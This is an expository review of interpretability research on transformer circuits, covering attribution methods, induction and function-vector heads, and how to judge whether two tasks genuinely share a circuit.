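Attribution methods can disagree even when the model, task and prompts are the same. Li and Subramani compared the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task, and measured a Jaccard overlap of 0.23 between the component circuits and 0.16 between the neuron circuits. The component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

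Part of the reason is that the methods tend to select different kinds of component. In Gemma 2 2B, attention heads made up at most 17% of each EAP-IG circuit but between 39% and 81% of each RelP circuit. RelP also computed gradients on the corrupted prompt, while EAP-IG used blends of both prompts. A high overlap between tasks may therefore partly reflect a method's tendency to select certain components, and comparing one task's EAP-IG circuit with another's RelP circuit would be close to meaningless.

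The necessity test gives some reason to prefer EAP-IG for component circuits. On average, removing a component circuit found by EAP-IG reduced accuracy more than removing random components did, by 56% of the model's original accuracy. For RelP, the difference was 11%. The two methods did about equally well on neuron circuits, so neither is better in general.

Scores computed directly on a model can also be unreliable. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) learned to convert component scores from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters into scores for one with 3 billion. They measured average faithfulness across circuits of different sizes. On addition, a task the conversion was not trained on, the converted scores reached 0.51. EAP-IG-style scores computed directly on the larger model reached 0.26, hardly better than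 the 0.25 from a random conversion.

### When different circuits do the same thing

A single method can also find different circuits for the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) a simple copying task. Each prompt contained a sequence of random words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and the model had to supply the next word. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each model, 75 in all, by repeatedly removing edges that barely affected the output.

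The circuits for rare words looked different from those for common words and were larger. But edges found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and the edges shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Repeating the extraction within one band also produced different circuits. The circuits probably differ because the network has several routes for the same information and small differences in the data determine which one the algorithm keeps.

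Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests correctly found two mechanisms. The researchers also found that a common shortcut can make a circuit look more accurate than it is. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those outside the circuit, and doing so raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

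Larger changes to the prompts can reveal real differences within a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) varied features such as sentence structure and the number of people mentioned. Of 136 pairs of variants, 86 transferred in only one direction: the circuit for one variant worked on the other, but not the reverse. The median edge overlap was 0.55 for these pairs and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, so overlap did not distinguish the two cases.

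An overlap between two tasks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much two circuits extracted for the same task overlap. If repeated extractions for addition share only half their edges, an overlap of 0.5 between addition and subtraction could be the highest the method can produce. Researchers can estimate this maximum by repeating the extraction on new prompts, and can reduce the noise by keeping only the edges that appear in most runs.

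## Induction heads and other attention heads behind in-context learning

Induction heads are probably the best-understood reusable part of a language model. They contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. For example, a model can repeat a name from earlier in a text or work out a task from a few solved examples (few-shot learning).

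### How two heads continue a pattern

Suppose a model has to predict the next token in the sequence A B C A B, an example from Barez and colleagues. The obvious guess is C, because C followed B last time. A transformer can make this prediction with two attention heads in different layers.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. It attends from each position to the one before and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. Each position then holds its own token and a record of the previous one:

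| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Record of the previous token | none | A | B | C | A |

The induction head works in a later layer. The current token at position 5 is B, so the head's query matches positions whose record is also B. Only position 3 matches, so the head copies the token there, C, into the stream at position 5, which raises the logit of C.

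The induction head couldn't do this without the previous-token head. A head computes each attention score from the contents of two positions, and position 3 contains only C until the previous-token head adds a record that B came before it. This is why ordinary transformers with a single layer never develop induction heads.

The mechanism doesn't depend on what A, B and C are, so it works for surnames, variable names and nonsense. Researchers make use of this to find induction heads. They run the model on a random sequence r₁, r₂, …, r₅₀ followed by an exact copy r′₁, r′₂, …, r′₅₀, and compute for each head

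prefix-matching score = average over i of the attention from r′ᵢ to rᵢ₊₁

A score near 1 means the head attends almost entirely to the token that followed the current token the first time it appeared. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of English doesn't help. An induction head should also pass a copying test by raising the probability of the token it attends to.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applied both tests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and only 7 of the model's 1,024 heads passed. Those 7 included none of the ten heads that did most to make the model follow an opinion in the prompt. So a model can pick up an answer from its prompt without relying mainly on induction heads.

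### The evidence in 2022

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large language models. They studied 34 transformers during training and measured in-context learning as the model's loss on the 50th token of a text minus its loss on the 500th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so the difference shows how much a longer context improves prediction.

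This difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared during the same period, and the overall training loss had a visible bump. One-layer models had neither the heads nor the improvement.

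Many other things could have changed at the same time, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make induction easier. They let each head blend the key at position j with the key at the previous position:

new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

The model learns s, a value between 0 and 1, during training. With this change, a head can match on the previous token without help from another head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the early improvement, but larger models might come to rely on something else later in training.

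The strongest evidence came from ablations by Olsson and colleagues, who found that removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. Their results for small models with MLP blocks were less conclusive, and they did not ablate their full-scale models. They described the evidence that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in large models as medium in strength and correlational.

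They did find suggestive examples in a model with 13 billion parameters. One head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 also attended to the right words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another helped to label short phrases by their pattern. At "January bird", it attended mainly to the earlier phrase "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word. On similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions.

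Researchers have since ablated attention heads in larger models, on tasks that copying can solve. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from three models that were predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing random heads did little harm to any of them.

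Arditi (2026), in the ICLR blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, used ablation to test whether a model learns in context by building a map of its input. Llama-3.1-8B read a random walk on a 4 × 4 grid of words, in which each word was a neighbor of the one before. After about 1,000 tokens, the model gave about 90% of its probability to valid next words, and its representations of the 16 words had come to resemble the grid. Park and colleagues, who designed the task, had concluded that the model reorganizes its representations into a map and uses the map to predict the next word.

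Arditi proposed a simpler explanation. If "bird" once followed "apple", the two must be neighbors, so a model that just recalls earlier pairs will always make valid moves. Removing the top 4 induction heads cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.60, and removing the top 32 cut it to 0.40. Removing 32 random heads left accuracy around 0.85. The grid was still visible after removing the top 32 induction heads, so the map alone was not enough to solve the task.

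The grid could be a side effect of the previous-token heads, which mix each word's representation with that of a neighbor. Arditi showed that one round of this mixing turns 16 random vectors into a recognizable grid. But the mixing doesn't fully explain why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, because previous-token heads are active from the start.

### Function vectors

Copying cannot fully explain few-shot learning, because the answer often doesn't appear in the prompt. If the examples are "hot, cold" and "tall, short", a model asked about "early" has to produce "late".

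In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. They computed each head's average output on prompts for a task such as antonyms. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so the prompt no longer showed the rule, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. If the probability of the correct antonym rose, that head probably carried information about the task.

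They repeated this for many tasks and kept the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept 10 of its 448 heads. The sum of these heads' average outputs on a task is the task's function vector:

v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀

Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model do the task without any examples. Across six tasks, including antonyms, French translation and capital cities, it raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer correctly with ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with an antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

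The vectors had little effect when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers, which suggests that they specify the task and that later components carry it out. The same ten heads therefore serve both antonyms and capital cities, even though the two tasks require different knowledge. If training on antonyms made these heads better at identifying tasks, it might help with many other few-shot prompts, but it wouldn't supply the knowledge those prompts require.

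### Comparing the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether few-shot learning depends more on induction heads or on function-vector heads. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and took the top 2% of heads of each kind. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But in most models, the function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95% of all heads.

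Because of this correlation, removing the heads with the highest induction scores can also remove heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations of each kind of head while sparing any that scored in the top 2% for the other kind. On 19 tasks with ten examples each, removing function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

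The result was different when they used Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models with over 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 results therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to refer to two different abilities. Copying helps to predict the many repeated names and phrases in a long text, while completing an antonym prompt depends more on recognizing the task.

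The two kinds of head may still have a common origin. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Some heads had high induction scores at first, then lost them as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. They speculate that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism.

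*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also found that function-vector heads emerge later than induction heads. This order doesn't show that the earlier heads help produce the later ones. Discouraging copying during training makes that easier to test. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) did this by excluding from the training loss any token that an induction circuit could predict. The resulting models copied much less and showed no abrupt change early in training, but they still learned few-shot tasks whose answers were not in the prompt. This suggests that few-shot learning doesn't require the usual sudden formation of induction heads, though some copying remained, so induction may have made a small contribution.

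### Copying tokens and copying meanings

The translation head that Olsson and colleagues found suggests that a single head may copy both exact tokens and meanings. But in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that these two kinds of copying are mostly done by different heads.

Feucht and colleagues used words that consist of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which a tokenizer might split into "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies one token at a time should help only with the next token, "w", while a head that copies the whole word should also make "ax" more likely in advance. They patched each head's output into a prompt that did not contain the word and measured the probability of the word's second token. They called the heads with the largest effect concept induction heads. These heads tended to attend to the end of a word, where the model has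 already combined its tokens into a meaning. Token induction heads attended to the next token. Few heads ranked near the top for both kinds.

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models lists of ten words followed by the same words translated, copied or otherwise changed. In Llama-2-7b, removing concept heads harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms, but did not affect exact copying. Removing token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy random tokens, but not its ability to translate. The model could still copy English words after either removal, because either type of head can do this. Results were similar in Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

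With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it had previously copied exactly. Llama-3-8b even rewrote a loop in a computer program as a single line that did the same thing.

Concept heads and function-vector heads also have different roles, although the top concept-copying head was also the top function-vector head in both Llama models. Feucht and colleagues patched the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. Llama-2-7b then output the word from the Spanish prompt, but in Chinese. When they patched function-vector heads between translation prompts, the output word kept its meaning but changed language.

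| Kind of head | Where it mainly attends | What it passes on | What its removal harms most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token induction | The token after an earlier match | That token | Exact copying of random tokens |
| Concept induction | The end of the relevant word | The word's meaning | Translation, synonyms and antonyms |
| Function-vector | The answers in the examples | Which task to do | Few-shot tasks other than exact copying |

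### Matching by category

In some few-shot tasks, copying is useful only after the model has recognized a category. For example, a prompt may label complaints "bar" and compliments "foo", then give a new complaint. The correct label, "bar", is in the prompt, but the new complaint may share no words with the earlier ones.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn from examples in the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads in the middle layers copy the category of each sentence to the label that follows it. About 90 heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, then find the labels whose stored category matches the new sentence and copy the label. This closely resembles the two-head circuit that continues A B C A B, but with categories in place of tokens. Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability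 journal, describes a similar head that matches the sounds at the ends of lines of poetry.

Gao and Gao tested the reader heads by changing the category of one example and patching the outputs of 20 of these heads from the changed prompt into the original. This reproduced about 60% of the change's effect on the model's preference for the correct label in Qwen3-4B, all of it in SmolLM3-3B, and about half in Llama-3.2-3B, although no single head was essential.

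The standard induction test did not identify these heads well in Llama-3.2-3B. Removing the 16 heads with the highest induction scores strengthened the model's preference for the correct label, because those heads had been reducing the readers' attention to the labels. Gao and Gao studied only short sentences with two categories and at most twelve examples, so other few-shot tasks may work differently.

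### What widely used heads can explain about transfer

Copying, labeling by example and translation all seem to use a similar method. Some attention heads attach information to a position, and later heads find that position by matching the information and copy something from it. This fits fairly well with the idea that tasks share a set of circuits, although the set includes several versions of this circuit, and different tasks use different ones.

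The number of induction heads also depends on the architecture. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in copying mechanism. They copied random sequences better than ordinary models of the same size, but had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models.

A part that almost every task uses explains little about why training on one task helps some tasks but not others. If training on translation makes a model better at producing synonyms but not at arithmetic, and all three tasks rely on the same previous-token heads, those heads can't explain the difference, because arithmetic uses them too.

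There may also be little left to improve in induction heads, because they form in roughly the first 1–2% of a large model's training, long before anyone fine-tunes it on mathematics or law. Later training can still change how much a model relies on heads of this general kind. Gao and Gao found that brief fine-tuning on prompts with many examples tripled the importance of the readers. Such a change might also help with other tasks that use the readers, and should help less with tasks that don't.

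Concept induction heads allow a more specific prediction because only some tasks need them. If these heads cause transfer, training on translation should help with synonyms more than with copying random tokens. Feucht and colleagues removed heads but did not train them, so their results support the prediction only indirectly.

It would also matter whether a shared head helps or harms each task. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models prompts in which they had to infer a rule about pairs of numbers, such as whether their sum was greater than 7. Some heads that responded to the examples supported the correct answer, and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The models were only 55% to 61% accurate on these questions, which had two possible answers, so the heads may behave differently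 in a model that has mastered the tasks.

One group of attention heads suppressed correct answers on a number task but supported them on an antonym task, where removing the group lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56. Training that strengthened this group could therefore improve performance on antonyms while making the number task worse. A simple count of the heads shared by the two tasks would include this group without showing that it has opposite effects on them.

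## Measuring how far two tasks share a circuit

Once researchers have found a circuit for each of two tasks, they can count the parts that appear in both. A high count is sometimes evidence of a common mechanism, but the count also depends on the size of the circuits, the kind of part counted, and how many parts almost any two tasks would share.

### Names and colors

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. One was the indirect object task, for example completing "Matthew and Robert went to school. Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". Its circuit works in three steps:

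1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "Robert" has appeared before.
2. Three inhibition heads use this information to write a signal at the last position, which steers later heads away from "Robert".
3. Mover heads at the last position attend to the remaining name, "Matthew", and copy it.

The circuit also includes a negative mover head, which attends to "Robert" and lowers its logit.

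The other task was Colored Objects. The prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then ask for the color of the pencil. The same kinds of head detect that "pencil" occurs twice. Three content gatherer heads carry information about the object in question to the last position, and mover heads copy one of the colors. In both tasks the model uses a repeated word to decide what to copy, but it avoids copying the repeated name in the first task and uses the repeated object to locate the color in the second.

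Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads at each stage of the search. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both, an overlap of 78%. The other seven were the inhibition heads and the negative mover head in the first task, and the content gatherers in the second.

GPT-2 Medium always answered the color question with one of the three listed colors, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The three inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colors, including the right one. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colors, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

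This repair required knowing the right answer in advance, so it does not show how well the model could have done on its own. Part of the gain was also nearly guaranteed, because the negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Changing this head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing the inhibition heads is more informative because they work mainly through other heads. Changing only these raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colors, as expected from the indirect object circuit. The connection between inhibition and mover heads therefore works in both tasks, although the model uses it well in only one.

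Comparing only the highest-ranked heads can miss real sharing in larger models, because they have more heads that can do a given job. The ten most important heads for the indirect object task and the ten for Colored Objects had five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the ten indirect object heads in GPT-2 XL did the same job in Colored Objects, four as movers and one as a negative mover, but ranked below the top ten for that task.

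### Sequences and string edits

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied three more obviously related tasks. GPT-2 small had to continue a sequence of numerals, number words or months scattered through sentences, such as ones about when people were born. To find each circuit, they removed components one at a time and kept those whose removal pushed the logit difference below 80% of its original value.

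Four heads were important in all three circuits. Removing any one of them from a circuit lowered performance by 28% to 79%. One head responds to neighboring members of an ordered sequence. When the months in a prompt were in order and the numerals were shuffled, it connected the months with each other but did not connect the numerals with each other. Another head seems to pass this information to the last position, and a third promotes the next member of the sequence. The fourth detects repeated words of any kind, so it probably matters because the sentences are repetitive.

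The head that promotes the next member of a sequence also raised "eighth" and "ninth" when given "August". This suggests that the head works partly with position in an order, which months and numbers share. An MLP block in the same layer appears to be mostly responsible for producing the answer.

Lan and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other tasks, ablating the rest of the network. The table shows the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remained.

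| Circuit left in place | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Indirect object | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The last row is a control, which shows that an arbitrary circuit can't continue a sequence. The other rows show that sharing is uneven. The numerals circuit recovered more than 100% of the performance on months, but the months circuit recovered less than half of the performance on numerals. A score can exceed 100% if some of the ablated parts had favored the wrong answer. All but one of the heads in the numerals circuit also belonged to the number-words circuit, which apparently needs additional parts to handle the words.

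In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), Mondorf, Wold and Plank asked whether circuits can be combined. They trained a small transformer, with about 58 million parameters, on ten ways of editing a string of symbols, including copying it, repeating it, reversing it, swapping its first and last symbols, and "echo", which repeats only the last symbol. For each edit, they found a circuit consisting of individual activations within the attention and MLP blocks.

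Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.20 to 0.30. The highest values, 0.36 to 0.42, were among the circuits for reversing, swapping, and shifting the first symbol to the end. Even so, these circuits were poor substitutes for each other. The swap circuit reversed 27% of strings correctly, and the reverse circuit swapped only 1% correctly. The repeat circuit copied 90% of strings correctly, which makes sense because repeating a string includes copying it.

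A circuit can also appear to work on another task when it doesn't. On the swap task, the copy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 across all output symbols, but copying and swapping produce the same symbols in the middle of the string. At the positions where the two answers differ, the copy circuit's faithfulness was 0.01.

Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could echo, but a merged circuit containing the parts of both did so with 78% accuracy. Merging swap and reverse gave 33% accuracy on shifting, which neither could do well alone. This fits the idea that circuits are reusable tools, but some of the improvement may come from size alone, because a merged circuit keeps more of the original network, and the full network could already echo almost perfectly. Merging also lowered the reverse circuit's accuracy on its own task, from 96% to 45%, when it was combined with the swap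 circuit. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding parts may shift the activations toward a form suited to another task the network has learned.

### How much overlap chance would produce

Suppose that one circuit contains a fraction p of a model's parts and another contains a fraction q. If the model has N parts and both circuits are random selections, they will share about Npq parts, and about N(p + q − pq) parts will be in at least one of them. So

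expected Jaccard overlap ≈ pq / (p + q − pq)

When the circuits are the same size, the overlap expected by chance simplifies to p / (2 − p), where p is the fraction of the parts that each circuit contains. It is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05, for circuits with 10% of the parts, 0.18 for circuits with 30%, and 0.33 for circuits with half. An overlap of 0.3 is therefore well above chance for circuits with 10% of the parts but slightly below it for circuits with half of them.

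Merullo and colleagues' circuits contained 29 and 28 heads. Random sets of those sizes would share about two heads, an overlap of 0.04, so the measured overlap of 0.78 is far above chance. Lan and colleagues' three circuits in a larger model, Llama-2-7B, also overlap more than chance predicts. Each contained roughly 80 to 90 of the model's 1,024 heads, and all three shared 16 heads, while random sets would share less than one on average.

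The results for the string edits are less clear. The copy circuit contained about 13% of the activations and the repeat circuit about 20%, so their expected overlap by chance is only 0.09. But the largest circuit, for joining two strings in reverse order, contained 39%. Two random circuits of that size would have an overlap of 0.24, in the middle of the range that Mondorf and colleagues found for most pairs.

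The overlap between unrelated tasks is a fairer baseline than random selection. Merullo and colleagues measured it with two additional tasks. The first was to complete the year in which a war ended. Of the 18 components in its circuit, 4 were also in the Colored Objects circuit and 3 were in the indirect object circuit. The second was to name a country's capital, and 4 of the 16 components in its circuit were in both of the original circuits.

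These figures are much lower than 78%, but they aren't fully comparable with it. MLP blocks contributed much of the computation in the two additional tasks. In the original pair, Merullo and colleagues searched only for attention heads and let the MLP blocks respond as usual, so the 78% doesn't measure whether those tasks use the same MLP blocks.

### When every task needs the same components

Li and Subramani give the main reason to distrust overlap between components. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions, indirect objects, questions about the colors of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They asked whether removing a task's circuit harms that task more than removing the circuit of some other task. Their measure, the specificity gap, is

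gap = drop on task A without A's circuit − average drop on A without each other task's circuit

If removing addition's own circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by an average of 55, the gap is 5 points. The table gives the averages over all tasks and models.

| Parts in the circuit | Attribution method | Gap with zero ablation | Gap with mean ablation |
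|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components | RelP | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

For components, it hardly mattered whether the circuit removed was the task's own or another task's. Even the 5.4-point gap for RelP came almost entirely from two versions of Gemma 2 2B, where it was 13 to 14 points. In the other three models it was close to zero. For neurons, removing the task's own circuit had a far larger effect than removing another task's.

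The tasks shared mostly MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads. One attended mainly to the beginning of the text, as heads often do when they have nothing useful to copy, and the other two attended to relevant words in every task.

Such an overlap can mean very little, as in the Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads, and its EAP-IG circuits contained about 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. The measured Jaccard overlaps between tasks averaged between 0.8 and 0.9, but two random selections of 24 of the 26 MLP blocks would have an overlap of about 0.86. Once we know that the method selects MLP blocks, we learn almost nothing about the tasks from the overlap.

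The near-zero specificity gap in these models is also unsurprising, because removing almost every MLP block would probably ruin any task, whichever circuit the blocks came from. A small gap therefore shows that component circuits can't separate the tasks, but it doesn't show whether the tasks use the same neurons within the blocks.

Li and Subramani also divided each pair of circuits into shared parts and parts exclusive to one circuit, using only components that were important in every example. Removing the shared parts did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the parts exclusive to addition's circuit cut accuracy on addition by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks. So a task can have components of its own, even when the units are this large. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive parts harmed other tasks about as much as the task they came from, or more.

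### Why smaller parts don't settle it

Neuron circuits are specific, but almost no neurons were important in as many as 85% of a task's examples. If two prompts for the same task share few important neurons, low overlap between two different tasks isn't good evidence that their mechanisms differ.

The neurons that do recur also may not be the ones the task depends on. On the indirect object task, removing them left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani then tested sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, while removing each example's own most important features made the correct name far less probable. They concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the right name differ from sentence to sentence. In general, feature circuits were about as specific as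 neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

What a researcher concludes about a network can therefore depend on the choice of granularity. In the same model, comparing components suggests something like a general core, while comparing neurons suggests a set of specialized neurons.

Li and Subramani also consider the possibility that the low specificity of components is a property of the models rather than a flaw in the method. Training may favor mechanisms that serve many tasks, such as finding a relevant item and connecting it with another, and this reuse might help models generalize. If so, the common core deserves study for its own sake. This explanation is plausible, but it would account for broad transfer better than selective transfer.

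Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies, including the three above, did not establish whether shared parts reflect a shared method or are just parts that every task needs. This criticism does not apply equally to all three. Merullo and colleagues found little overlap with unrelated tasks, and their intervention had the effects that the first circuit predicted. Lan and colleagues found that an unrelated circuit failed on all three sequences. Mondorf and colleagues compared only string edits, so some of the overlap they found may come from parts that any edit would need.

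Li and Subramani tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters, on tasks that don't require several steps of written reasoning. They point out that a larger model might have room for circuits that are both stable across examples and different for each task.

### Several mechanisms under one name

Comparing the circuits of two tasks assumes that each task has one circuit, which *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* gives reasons to doubt. Only 43 of its 136 pairs of variants of the same task had circuits that each worked on the other variant. In most of the other pairs, only one circuit worked on the other variant, and in 7 pairs neither did.

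Overlap predicted these outcomes poorly. The pairs that failed in both directions had a median Jaccard overlap of 0.45 between edges, not far below the median of about 0.55 for the others.

Overlap was more helpful within one family of prompts, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read a list of items in boxes and had to say what a particular box contained. The circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Overlap was between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighboring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth, and the circuits became worse substitutes for each other as the positions moved apart. Prompts about boxes made up 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe this task. In all nine pairs of variants of a simple copying task, each variant's circuit worked on the other.

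The paper also shows that a single circuit can contain two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the arithmetic circuit failed on the boxes task, with a faithfulness of −0.17, and the boxes circuit reached only 0.12 on arithmetic. A circuit extracted from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. Only 28% of its edges were in both of the separate circuits, and most of the rest came from one or the other, so it was largely a combination of two separate mechanisms. A "reasoning circuit" extracted from a varied set of problems could be a similar collection, even if its faithfulness is high.

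### What a sound claim of overlap needs

The following checks would rule out most of the errors described above:

1. Repeat each task's extraction on new prompts, to find the highest overlap the method can produce.
2. Measure the overlap with unrelated tasks in the same format, using the same method and circuits of the same size.
3. Report attention heads and MLP blocks separately, and check whether the result survives at a finer granularity.
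4. Run each circuit on the other task, in both directions, and score only the outputs on which the tasks differ.
5. Remove the common parts and compare the damage with the damage to an unrelated task, and with the effect of removing random parts of the same type from the same layers.

The first two checks provide a scale for the raw number:

adjusted overlap = (J − J_unrelated) / (J_repeat − J_unrelated)

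Here J is the overlap between the two tasks, J_unrelated is the average overlap with unrelated tasks, and J_repeat is the overlap between repeated extractions for the same task. To use invented numbers, if J is 0.60, J_unrelated is 0.50 and J_repeat is 0.75, the adjusted overlap is (0.60 − 0.50)/(0.75 − 0.50), or 0.4. The two tasks share more than unrelated tasks do, but much less than one might think from the raw overlap of 0.60. If J_repeat is hardly higher than J_unrelated, the method can't distinguish between tasks and the adjusted overlap is meaningless.

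A recent experiment shows how to do the last check without choosing the parts to fit the result. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Li, Khargonekar and Shen gave Pythia-410M long strings of repeated letters and varied the numbers of Bs and Cs. They selected eight attention heads that carried the effect of this change on the model's preference between "yes" and "no", then tested the same eight heads on ordinary language. The model read sixteen reports about whether something was open or closed and had to answer whether more of them supported one state than the other. The reports included negations and were balanced to mention both states equally often.

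Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while removing random sets of eight heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8. Li and colleagues chose the heads using only strings of letters, so they could not have picked heads to suit the reports. But both tasks required a yes or no answer, so the heads might help with yes-or-no questions in general. Removing them during a yes-or-no task that doesn't involve weighing evidence would help distinguish this explanation from a shared circuit for weighing evidence.

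## Testing whether a shared part does the same job in each task

An attention head that two tasks need may do a different job in each. For example, it might carry the search condition in one task and the answer format in the other.

Patching a head's activation from one task into another can show whether the head does the same job in both, if its proposed function predicts how the answer should change. Suppose researchers think that a head holds the condition in a search, such as "is a fruit". In task A, the model has to find the fruit in a list containing a bus, a peach and a pen. In task B, it has to count the vehicles among a truck, a plum, a pear and a drum. If the head holds the condition in both tasks, patching its activation from A into B should make the model count fruits instead of vehicles, so a change in its answer from one to two would suggest that the researchers are right.

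| Answer to task B after patching | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One | The head has no effect on this task, or other heads make up for the change |
| Two | The head holds the condition in both tasks |
| Peach | The head carries the answer to task A, not the condition |
| Something else | The inserted activation disrupts the model |

The test works only if these answers differ from one another, so the choice of prompts matters a lot.

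### Conditions that move between lists

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this kind on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The tests used six tasks: picking the item that fits a condition, picking it by its letter in a multiple-choice list, naming the first item that fits, naming the last, counting the items that fit, and checking whether any item fits.

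Sen Sharma and colleagues patched only the query that a head computes at the end of the prompt and compares with the keys of the listed items. When a head that had been attending to the vehicle in a list received the query from a search for fruit, it attended to the fruit instead. Changing one head was often not enough to change the model's answer, partly because other heads counteracted the change. They therefore trained a switch for every head and selected a small set that worked together, which they call filter heads. For the basic selection task, this set contained 79 of the model's 5,120 heads.

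Inserting the queries of all 79 heads made the model choose the item that fit the inserted condition in 86% of trials. The success rate was still 80% when nothing in the original list fit the condition, so the heads weren't just carrying over an answer from that list. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model search for either, which worked 65% of the time.

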